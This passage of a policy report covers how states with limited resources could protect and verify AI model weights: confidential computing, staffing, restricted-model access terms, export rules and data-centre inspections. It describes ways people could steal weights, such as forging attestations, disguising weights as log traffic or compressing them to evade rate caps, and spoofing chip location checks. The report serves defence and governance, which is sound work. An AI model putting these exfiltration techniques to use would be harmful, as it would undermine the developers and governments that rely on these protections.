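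For most states with limited resources, SL3 is a better first target than SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which an organisation should be able to introduce in six to 12 months. Each member of a team of 12 would have to introduce about 22 controls while keeping the service running. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, so SL3 would not be a low standard. But it is not meant to stop OC4 operations, so it suits an older or less dangerous model better than a current one that foreign intelligence services badly want.

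### Releasing weights to a machine that has passed a check

Confidential computing offers a compromise between foreign control and national custody. The machines can stand in a ministry's own building while the developer keeps the key to the weights, so the ministry's administrators cannot read them. The process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker puts a secret signing key into the chip. A matching public key lets others check signatures without learning the secret one.
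2. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a measurement of its firmware and software. The measurement is a short number computed from the code, and in practice any change to the code produces a different number.
3. The developer's key service sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the measurement and this number together, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The signed report is the attestation.
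4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved software.
5. If both are right, the service sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection. The machine decrypts the weights only inside its protected memory.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* stresses the order of these steps, because the weights must stay encrypted until the machine has passed the check. The same arrangement can also protect the customer. In an NVIDIA design, the developer alone controls the weights, while the customer controls the inputs, where the answers go and what is logged. A ministry could then ask about weaknesses in its tax system without the developer seeing the question. However, this would also prevent the developer from detecting misuse, unless the approved software included its own filters.

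The direct cost of confidential computing appears small. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims that protected systems reach 98% of unprotected performance, which would mean buying about 2% more chips for the same output. That is a vendor's figure for its own product, and performance will vary with the job. Many customers are still learning to use the technology. In an industry survey reported by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations used it in production and 57% were piloting it, though one of the survey's two sponsors promotes the technology.

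A machine in somebody else's building still requires some trust between the parties, although Irregular, a security company that published a paper on the subject with Anthropic, describes cloud services in which "no party needs to trust another". Thiergart and colleagues point out that the commercial products' threat models exclude physical attacks, and that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also notes that current protections were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

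In 2025, academic researchers showed that some physical attacks had become cheap. Battering RAM gave access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost about $50. TEE.fail worked on newer memory and needed less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers behind TEE.fail extracted signing keys and used them to produce false attestations, including ones that undermined the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs.

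A false attestation does more damage than a leak from one machine. The developer's key service would receive a valid signature and an approved measurement, so it would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. A developer in another country would have no obvious way to detect this.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, so they concern a developer much less in its own guarded building, where a thief has to get past the guards and finish before anyone notices. A host government may employ the guards, and can remove a server for a week and claim it needs maintenance. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against the host government, which is the party a developer would most like it to restrain. It still helps against dishonest administrators who work remotely and criminals who have taken over the surrounding software.

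Seals, cameras and inspectors could make physical tampering harder to hide. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger protection called a "secure weight module", which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device with no general-purpose software. If such a module existed and survived serious attempts to break it, developers could place models in countries whose governments they do not fully trust. For now, developers should assume that whoever controls the building can eventually get the weights.

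### What a state can buy, borrow or only do itself

A small state can buy equipment for a secure facility and borrow skills from friendly states or companies, but some functions depend on public authority that only the host state has.

| Need | Where it can come from | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, diodes, encryptors, shielded racks | Bought | Checking that the delivered equipment works as promised |
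| A turnkey site, which a supplier hands over ready to run | Bought | Supervising the builder and keeping the plans secret |
| Daily operation | Borrowed from a foreign operator | The operator also answers to its home government |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Borrowed from a shared centre | Someone local must act on an alarm |
| Help after a break-in | Borrowed from an allied incident team | Keeping the evidence intact until it arrives |
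| Staff vetting and counter-intelligence | Supplied at home | Finding investigators who are themselves trustworthy |
| Police response and courts | Supplied at home | Speed, and independence from political pressure |
| Reliable power | Mostly supplied at home | Generators cover gaps but need fuel |

Even buying the equipment takes some skill. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting them, to check that the chips block access to memory and reject unsigned code. A state without a suitable laboratory would have to pay an outside one. A few items are not on open sale. The draft suggests that encryptors certified by the US National Security Agency may be preferable to commercial ones, but only the US government and its contractors can obtain them.

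Shared monitoring would let several small states pay for one team to read their logs. It conflicts with RAND's preference for few connections, because the logs have to leave each facility. A data diode could send them to the shared centre without letting anyone there connect back to the facility. The state would also have to cap how much data this link can carry, or a thief could send the weights out disguised as logs. Analysts at a distant centre also couldn't go to the facility to investigate an alert, such as a door opening at three in the morning.

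Local police or guards have to respond to alarms. The SL5 draft adopts American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, which require a response within five minutes if secret material is lying open, or 15 if it is locked away. A site in a remote industrial park may need its own response force. That force should not be able to enter the enclave alone, since armed guards could also be insider threats.

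A government may be able to vet staff better than a private developer can. Thiergart and colleagues think private vetting is inherently limited and may not be good enough for SL5, because companies can use only the records the law lets them see. A state can give its investigators access to police, tax and intelligence files. But those files may be poor, and in a small country the investigator may well know the candidate personally. Borrowing investigators from another country would solve that second problem, but it would give a foreign intelligence service a list of people worth recruiting.

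Counter-intelligence, which means detecting and disrupting foreign spies, is also hard for an ally to supply. An ally can warn that a foreign service has approached an employee, but it will rarely have the legal power to question that employee, search a house or take the case to court. The host state also needs courts that can restrain its own agencies, because a developer may fear the state secretly seizing the servers more than a burglary.

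A draft that NIST published in July 2026 divides responsibility for a shared AI data centre among the operator, the customers and the model's owner, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The draft leaves out the host government, which is understandable in a voluntary American guide, since working police and courts can be assumed there. A developer that used the draft as a checklist abroad would miss the functions that no contract with an operator can provide.

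Power is less of an obstacle for a small inference site than for a large data centre. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports an estimated 751 megawatts for the Project Rainier site in Indiana, while racks of AI chips use between 30 and 250 kilowatts. Four racks at 100 kilowatts each would draw 0.4 megawatts before cooling, less than a thousandth of Rainier's load. If users can wait, the service could stop during a power cut, but locks, cameras and alarms must keep working, so they need batteries or a generator.

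A large site may need protection that few states can provide. On March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. Such an attack does not itself give anyone the weights, but it can leave servers in a damaged building while emergency crews enter and normal access checks are suspended. A small inference site is easier to hide and move, and probably less tempting to bomb.

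### How many people and how much money

A year has 8,760 hours, and one employee works about 1,700 of them after holidays, sickness and training. Keeping one post filled at all times therefore takes

8,760 / 1,700 = 5.2 people.

Three such posts take about 16 people. A rule that two people must always be present doubles the number for a post, which can make a small site's staffing unmanageable. The following example is for a national laboratory that runs its own model.

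| Posts | Hours to cover in a year | People |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst watching alarms and logs, at all hours | 8,760 | 5.2 |
| Two guards, at all hours | 17,520 | 10.3 |
| Two vetted operators inside, at all hours | 17,520 | 10.3 |
| The same two operators on weekdays only | 4,160 | 2.4 |

The laboratory needs about 26 people if operators are inside at all hours, and about 18 if it locks the machine room outside office hours. The intermittent service that Comer and Young favour would save about eight vetted specialists, who are likely to be harder to find than the guards. Neither total includes managers, vetting officers, repair engineers or spare staff in case several people leave at once.

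Remote use needs far fewer staff. Two weekday posts for managing accounts and answering the developer's queries would take between two and three people, plus someone on call at night. Under foreign-run hosting, the operator employs most of the technical staff, but the state should still have an official available at all times who can send police or order an emergency closure. Filling that post also takes five people.

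Salaries may be a modest part of the cost. At an assumed $50,000 each, the 26 people would cost $1.3 million a year, slightly more than the upper budget for a single OC3 attack. The state would have to pay this every year, even when there were no incidents. It might also have to pay far above the usual civil-service rate, because specialists who can run this facility could work for a bank or a foreign cloud company instead.

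Published construction costs are less helpful. Nevo puts full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars, but these would be joint projects between the US government and industry. He recommends starting with small pilots that would run models but not train them, and he gives no separate price for these. The SL5 draft does not price its controls either. A finance ministry can't budget sensibly for a four-rack site by scaling down Nevo's figure by chip count, because the costs of guards, shielding and engineering do not fall in proportion.

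Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a better indication of cost for one component. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, they propose a gateway that would record traffic in and out of a data centre and remove hidden channels. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with fairly cheap parts. Developing a version that a hostile intelligence service has tried and failed to defeat would cost more. Several states could share that cost, along with the cost of a standard building design.

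### What national rankings can tell a developer

The 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, scored 194 countries on their laws, technical institutions, national organisation, training and international cooperation, then sorted them into five tiers. The top tier had 46 countries: 20 in Europe, 11 in Asia and the Pacific, eight Arab states, five in Africa and two in the Americas. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were in the top tier.

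A high score on the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index is useful evidence that a state has a cybercrime law, a national incident team and somebody in charge of cybersecurity, all of which a developer needs when it reports a theft. The ITU relies heavily on questionnaires that governments answer and support with documents, so the index mainly records which institutions exist. It doesn't test whether the incident team would notice a patient intruder, or whether a technician at a particular site would accept a bribe.

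The United States was also in the top tier, yet IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have broken into critical American networks and stayed undetected for months or even years. No state can expect a place in that tier to protect it from such attackers.

Oxford University's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model covers how institutions work in more detail. Reviewers consult officials, companies and other groups in a country, then grade its capacities in five stages from "start-up" to "dynamic". They may find that a national strategy has no budget, or that an incident team barely operates. This makes the model more useful to a state deciding what to fix first. However, it assesses a country's general capacity, and a country with an excellent national programme can still have a badly run server room.

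Workforce totals have a similar limitation. The professional body ISC2 estimated in 2024 that the world had about 5.5 million cybersecurity workers and needed 4.8 million more. The second figure is based on what employers say they need, not on a count of vacancies. It suggests that small states will face stiff competition for staff. But a laboratory needs perhaps 20 people, and it matters more whether they have the right skills, can pass vetting and will stay than how large the global shortage is.

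An exercise at the actual site would give a developer much better evidence. Nevo proposes that American agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion, deception and insiders' credentials. Few limited-resource states could mount such an exercise, but an ally could run a smaller one for them. It could measure how long the intruders stayed unnoticed, how much data they got out and how quickly the police came. The state would have good reason to keep the results secret from everyone except the developer and the government that licenses the model.

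## On what security terms have states been given restricted models?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Over the following months, foreign organisations gained access to the model, lost access to its successor on the day of a US government order, and later regained access to models of this kind. They used all of these models as a remote service, so they had to protect accounts and answers rather than weights. In 2025, the US government had written terms for sending weights abroad, but it never enforced them.

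### How foreign users gained, lost and regained access

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model, began with 11 American companies and foundations and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of their use. After that, the price would be $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written. A ministry that had the model read 100 million tokens of code and write 10 million would pay $3,750. Thorough work means reading the code many times, so the bill would be higher, but price alone would not exclude many governments.

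On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, based in more than 15 countries and working in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet its security requirements first, but does not list them. According to the post, Anthropic chose these organisations because an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new participants included governments, and organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

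A week later, Anthropic launched two newer models. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for approved users and had fewer. The US order of June 12 barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, but left its other models running.

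The order did not depend on how well customers protected their accounts. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. This is one party's account of a dispute. Even so, a foreign power company with excellent security would have lost Mythos 5 at the same moment as a careless one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the shutdown caused frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

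A partial licence in late June eased the order. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that by late August Anthropic was again widening defenders' access to Mythos 5, partly through other security companies' products. On October 6, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access and moved existing Glasswing members to the highest level.

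### What a recipient has to accept

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current terms. Every applicant goes through an identity check and describes its security work. The other requirements depend on the level.

| Level | Work it allows | Approved users | Controls the applicant must say it has | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | No default limit | Multi-factor login; access keys for software replaced at least weekly | Two days |
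| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | 75 | Login that resists phishing, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 | All of the above, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

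A very small team can meet the requirements of the lowest level. They become somewhat stricter on December 15, 2026, when users will need phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived keys, but they are still modest compared with the 262 controls that RAND proposes for protecting weights at SL3. Anthropic can ask for less because it keeps the weights and can close a stolen account.

These requirements are published, but the application terms include no independent test of the recipient's security, such as an inspection or a practice break-in. Anthropic mostly accepts the applicant's word, though its software enforces a few rules. For example, it withholds access until the key settings are right and suspends access if an organisation exceeds its user limit. A company that wants to run test attacks on its own systems must also offer some evidence of a security programme. This can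 be a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a year of paying outsiders who report flaws.

Government teams do not have to provide this evidence. They must give their name, leader and approximate size, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and show that the testers are skilled, for instance with professional certificates. A ministry therefore has to prove more about its testers' skills than about its network's security.

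The logging terms may be harder for a government to accept. Participants must let Anthropic keep their data to check for misuse, and by default its staff may review requests that an automated system flags. Organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can avoid this, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control.

Approved users may work only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic gives separate permission. However, an approved firm may examine a customer's systems and hand over a finished report, as long as the customer never uses the model directly. A national cybersecurity centre that examines hospitals' software might need permission, depending on whether Anthropic counts the hospitals as the centre's customers. Hiring an approved firm could suit a state with hardly any specialists, or several states that want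 to share one team. The firm would then know about flaws in the state's systems, and the state would still need somebody to fix them.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists its reasons for turning applicants away: a country's laws, the risk that someone diverts the model to another use, and the risk that someone compels the user to share access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. A state with adequate login security could fail on these grounds, and the page doesn't specify which laws or countries are a problem, so a government that wanted to qualify would not know what to change.

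### India, and the regions missing from the June list

India asked for access to the restricted models and wanted to run its most sensitive work on machines in its own buildings. CERT-In, its national team for responding to cyberattacks, has a trial environment with weaker models.

Some Indian organisations probably did get access in June. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relying on a Financial Times report based on an unnamed source, lists India among 14 countries with new participants. That access was to a remote service. India is asking to run the model on premises, which would put the weights in an Indian building, and none of the three levels offers that. Confidential computing would reduce the risk to the weights but not remove it, so India's request would involve much heavier security duties than the access Anthropic has been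 offering.

CERT-In's trial can't show whether India could protect the weights of a stronger model, but it is useful preparation for using one. Anthropic says the slow part of the work is now confirming, reporting and repairing the flaws that such models find. Staff can practise these steps with a weaker model, which still produces findings to check and repairs to install.

None of the 14 countries is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The list is probably incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries. It also said it hoped to reach many more. Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, shared news of the August expansion with its readers, which shows interest but is not a request for access.

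Anthropic's focus on attacks that could affect more than 100 million people may explain part of this pattern. Zambia has about 20 million people, so an attack on its national grid could not reach that threshold, however well the grid company protected its accounts. Brazil and Indonesia are large enough, so population does not explain why the list omits them. States without access can still benefit, because many new participants maintain software that other countries use. If a supplier patches a flaw, Zambia's ministries can install the patch without access to the model, but they need someone to install it before attackers use the patch to work out the flaw.

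### The rule that would have set terms for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials were to refuse licences to export their weights by default, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

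The US AI Diffusion Rule made an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Australia. They could also store weights in most other countries if the building met security conditions. The full text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), excludes only Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

The rule treated the three arrangements for using a model differently. It placed few restrictions on remote use. It allowed a foreign company to host a model in a country like Malaysia if the company came from a partner country. A Malaysian national laboratory that wanted its own copy would have faced the presumption of refusal, even if its security was better than the foreign company's.

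BIS set these conditions for a building that held weights, among others:

- It had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services holding unclassified data, and pass a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor.
- It had to have no windows in the server area, and either guards on patrol at all hours or perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response.
- The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used.
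- The operator had to log how people used the model and cap the rate at which data could leave through each connection.
- The operator had to vet staff, watch for insider threats, and keep people who had worked for the Chinese government, among others, from entering unescorted.

Any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less had to be a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that only passes questions and answers. For the one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, stored at one byte per parameter, the threshold would be

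8 × 10¹² bits / 15.8 million seconds ≈ 0.5 megabits a second.

The ministry's cap of 0.4 megabits a second falls just below this threshold, but the condition does not specify whether to assume that a thief compresses the weights first. If the thief could reduce them to 1 bit per parameter, the threshold would drop to about 0.06 megabits a second, and the ministry's connection would need the extra protection.

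These terms went much further than Anthropic's programme, because they required an outsider to check the building every year. The round-the-clock security and yearly assessment would also have been expensive for a small site. The assessor had to have already certified a cloud company at FedRAMP High. Few states with limited resources are likely to have such a firm, so most would probably have had to hire one from abroad.

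No operator ever had to meet the rule's security conditions. Operators had a year to comply with the main ones, compared with 120 days for the rest of the rule, according to BIS (2025). In May 2025, before either deadline, the new US administration told officials not to enforce any of it. The rule therefore gives no evidence on whether a data centre in a poor country could have met the conditions. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to chips, in which BIS wrote that the old rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

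### What the Gulf states offered instead

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 18 partners, but they had the money to buy chips in large numbers. The US government licensed the American companies Nvidia and Cerebras to supply them. The licences reportedly required the buyers to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

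These licences covered chips, not weights, so they are not a direct precedent for restricted models. But a state needs chips to host a model, and the terms suggest what the US government valued in a wealthy buyer. A data centre in Texas does not protect a server in Riyadh, so the investment condition served American industry rather than security, whatever security duties accompanied it.

A draft rule from February 2026 gives some idea of those duties. In it, the Commerce Department was considering making its Gulf approach general policy. An order of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers of medium-sized installations would have had to disclose how they used the machines and admit American inspectors. A company that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have needed security assurances between governments, as well as investment in the United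 States. The department later withdrew the draft, and an official told Reuters that it never got past an early stage.

The draft would have been easier for a small inference site to meet than either the Gulf licences or the Diffusion Rule, since four racks hold far fewer than 1,000 chips. But it covered only hardware, so a state that bought chips under it would still have had to persuade a developer to put a restricted model on them.

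For a poor state, the Diffusion Rule's one advantage over negotiated terms was that its security conditions were public, so the government could work out how many guards and machines it would need. A state negotiating with Washington needs something to offer, which is easier for a government with billions to invest.

### Whether security decides who gets access

The case for tying access to proven security is strongest for weights, because one holder with weak security can undo everyone else's protection and nobody can recall a copy. The case is weaker for remote use, where the developer can close a stolen account and improve its checks after a mistake. The American terms are roughly consistent with this view, since they are light for accounts and heavy for weights.

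Security explains less about which countries got access. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company headquartered outside the partner countries could win approval to import large numbers of chips if it met all the security conditions and its government had an arrangement with Washington. It still could not store controlled weights in its home country in a building that it both owned and ran. This restriction depended on where the company was headquartered, so spending more on guards or engineers could not lift it.

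The June list of Glasswing countries looks similar. Of the 14, all but India and Switzerland were among the Diffusion Rule's partners. This could reflect alliances, but it could also reflect where the companies that maintain the world's most important software are based. The list is not enough to tell which, particularly because Anthropic did not publish the names of those it turned down.

Some critics attacked the Diffusion Rule as bad foreign policy, and ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported two of their objections. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told US senators that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on America for AI. The European Commission complained that it would reduce dozens of countries to second-tier status, and said that EU members were an economic opportunity for the United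 States, not a security risk. Both critics had a stake in the rule, since Microsoft sells cloud services abroad and the Commission speaks for states that the rule affected. Neither objection concerned the security of particular buildings, which the list of partners did not measure.

The security terms were more than a cover for trade. The limit on how fast weights could be transferred out is a sensible engineering measure with no obvious commercial benefit. The June 2026 order hurt trade by shutting off an American company's newest products everywhere, including in the United States and allied countries. Developers also have a real security reason to ask whether a government could force its own ministries or companies to hand over access, because strong passwords don't protect against court orders or coercion by secret police.

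The main problem is that a state can meet the technical terms and still have no assurance of access. A developer or licensing government could reduce this problem by publishing how it judges a country's laws and explaining its refusals. The state could then at least decide whether the required changes were worth making. This would not protect it from another order like the one in June, which no foreign customer could have prevented.

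### Open models as a base for a dependent state

That order is the best argument for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Washington could cut off a foreign ministry's access to Mythos 5 in an evening, but it could not have deleted a model already stored on the ministry's own servers. Open weights would also meet India's wish to keep sensitive work on premises, because the ministry would not have to send its questions to a foreign company. No developer could limit how many people used the model.

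The usual objection to open models is that they are weaker, but how much this matters depends on the attacker. A defender who uses the same open model as a criminal group on the same software is likely to find many of the same flaws, and can hope to repair them first. An intelligence service with a restricted model may exploit a flaw that the defender never finds. This gap might not last, however. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

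If that happens, a state will be able to get a model of this strength by waiting, but so will everyone who wants to attack that state. Open weights reduce a state's risk of being cut off, but not its risk of being attacked. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, and a state that uses it has to provide its own access checks, logs and updates.

Open models still need chips, which a licensing government can also restrict. But a state can rent machines from several companies and move an open model between them, whereas only Anthropic and its partners can provide Mythos.

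For a state whose access to a restricted model depends on another government's decisions, an open model is more reliable for work that can't stop, such as monitoring its networks. A restricted model is still worth seeking to find flaws that the open one misses. The state should ask for remote access, which has light security terms, and make sure its defences will still work when the service ends.

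## How can inspectors tell what an AI data centre is doing?

A data centre where AI models are answering questions looks the same from the inside as one where they are being trained. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, notes that an inspector standing beside a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Inspectors must therefore combine several kinds of evidence, much of it from outside the building.

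Suppose a foreign company runs a 10-megawatt data centre in a small host state. It declares 6,000 AI chips and says it uses them only for inference with a restricted model. The host state and the government that licensed the model both want to know whether this is true.

### The declaration and the sales records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes that operators declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Information about use is very sensitive because it can include model weights, data and code, so the paper proposes using software to check it without showing it to the inspectors. Information about ownership is less sensitive, and the paper points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A host state can ask for ownership declarations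 without waiting for a treaty, as Malaysia has planned to do.

A company's declaration doesn't prove what its data centre is doing, but it gives inspectors specific claims to test. They need to check whether the company is doing the work it declared, whether the same chips are also doing something else, and whether it has more chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues argue that monitoring is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect.

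A declaration also needs a rule for which chips to include. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 4,992 either way.

Inspectors then compare the declaration with records that the operator did not write. If the operator declared 6,000 chips but sales and customs papers show that it brought in 9,000, it has to account for the other 3,000, perhaps by producing resale contracts or letting inspectors visit its warehouse. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the fast memory those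 processors need.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to a particular company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, leaving 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites. Customs records also have gaps. For example, Malaysian and Chinese figures for the same server trade do not match.

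A chip register would reduce these gaps over time. Each chip would get an entry when it left the factory, and every later owner would have to report moving, selling or destroying it. Inspectors could check a random sample rather than track every chip, since a sample could reveal large diversions.

### Asking a chip where it is

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. It argues that several small sites may be able to train a model together, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Scher and Thiergart wrote the report for MIRI, an American institute that wants states to agree to halt or limit AI development.

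One of their methods lets a chip report its own location. Servers in several countries send it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the servers time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so

distance from the server ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

If a chip's reply arrives two milliseconds after a request is sent, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The test only narrows the chip's location to a region, and in parts of Africa or South-East Asia a circle of that size crosses several borders.

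The check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device in the expected place and send the real chip elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* of the report warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. The method also needs new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one. A host state could help narrow the region where a chip might be by contributing a trusted server on its territory.

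### Searching for sites that nobody declared

Satellite images are the best-known way to look for hidden data centres, and a foreign government can use them without permission. The main clue is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, which takes cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower but only 3% of other commercial buildings do, so towers beside a small building are suspicious. Infrared images can add evidence of the heat.

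Smaller sites lack this clue. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis, in which a program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the result holds only if nobody was trying to hide the sites, and they think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

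This threshold is far too high to detect someone running a restricted model. The one-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples fits in the memory of 16 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or two ordinary AI servers. Satellites may show that a state has no hidden training campus, but they can't show that nobody there is running a stolen model. One treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would start monitoring at 16 H100s, less than 1/600 of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

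Inspectors can also use electricity records to search for data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also have steady loads, so inspectors would still have to ask what each site they find is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. In the United States, a load of 0.1 megawatts does not stand out among millions of commercial customers.

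A small state may find this search easier, because its grid company probably has far fewer customers of that size and may know many of them. An official could call each customer whose steady load is unexplained. Foreign inspectors can't do the search without the grid company's help, and the search will miss sites that generate their own power.

### What a visit can establish

Inspectors at the declared site can count the servers, compare serial numbers with the register, look for rooms that are not on the plans, and install cameras and tamper-evident seals. Scher and Thiergart think states could start such visits immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready to use now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

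Sampling reduces the labour. If a fraction m of the declared servers is missing and inspectors check n servers at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

The company's 6,000 chips would fill 750 servers with eight chips each. If 5% of the servers were missing, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. If only two were missing, the chance would fall to about 15%. Two servers are enough to run a large model, so inspectors concerned about a restricted model have to count every server.

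Inspectors also see only what is there on the day they visit. An operator with enough warning could bring chips back from another site, so inspectors want cameras and the right to arrive at short notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed the scale consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". States can therefore start counting chips long before they can carry out the strictest audits.

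### How many chips run on 10 megawatts?

Before a visit, inspectors might try to estimate the number of chips from the site's electricity supply. Some of the power goes to cooling and other equipment. With an assumed overhead factor of 1.3, the computers get

10 MW / 1.3 = 7.7 MW.

The number of chips then depends on how much power each eight-chip server draws.

| Assumed draw per server | Servers | Chips |
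|---|---|---|
| 10.2 kilowatts | about 750 | about 6,000 |
| 6 kilowatts | about 1,280 | about 10,300 |

The first row matches the company's declaration. In the second, the site could hold 4,300 more chips than declared, with the same electricity bill. Both are plausible, because servers rarely run at full load all the time. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, is close to the second row.

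The electricity estimate still makes a declaration of 1,000 chips hard to believe and a true count of 50,000 very unlikely. But inspectors can't use it to determine whether this company is honest. For that, they have to count the chips on site or ask for sales records. Once they know the number of chips, they can use the electricity data as evidence of how hard the chips are working.

### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

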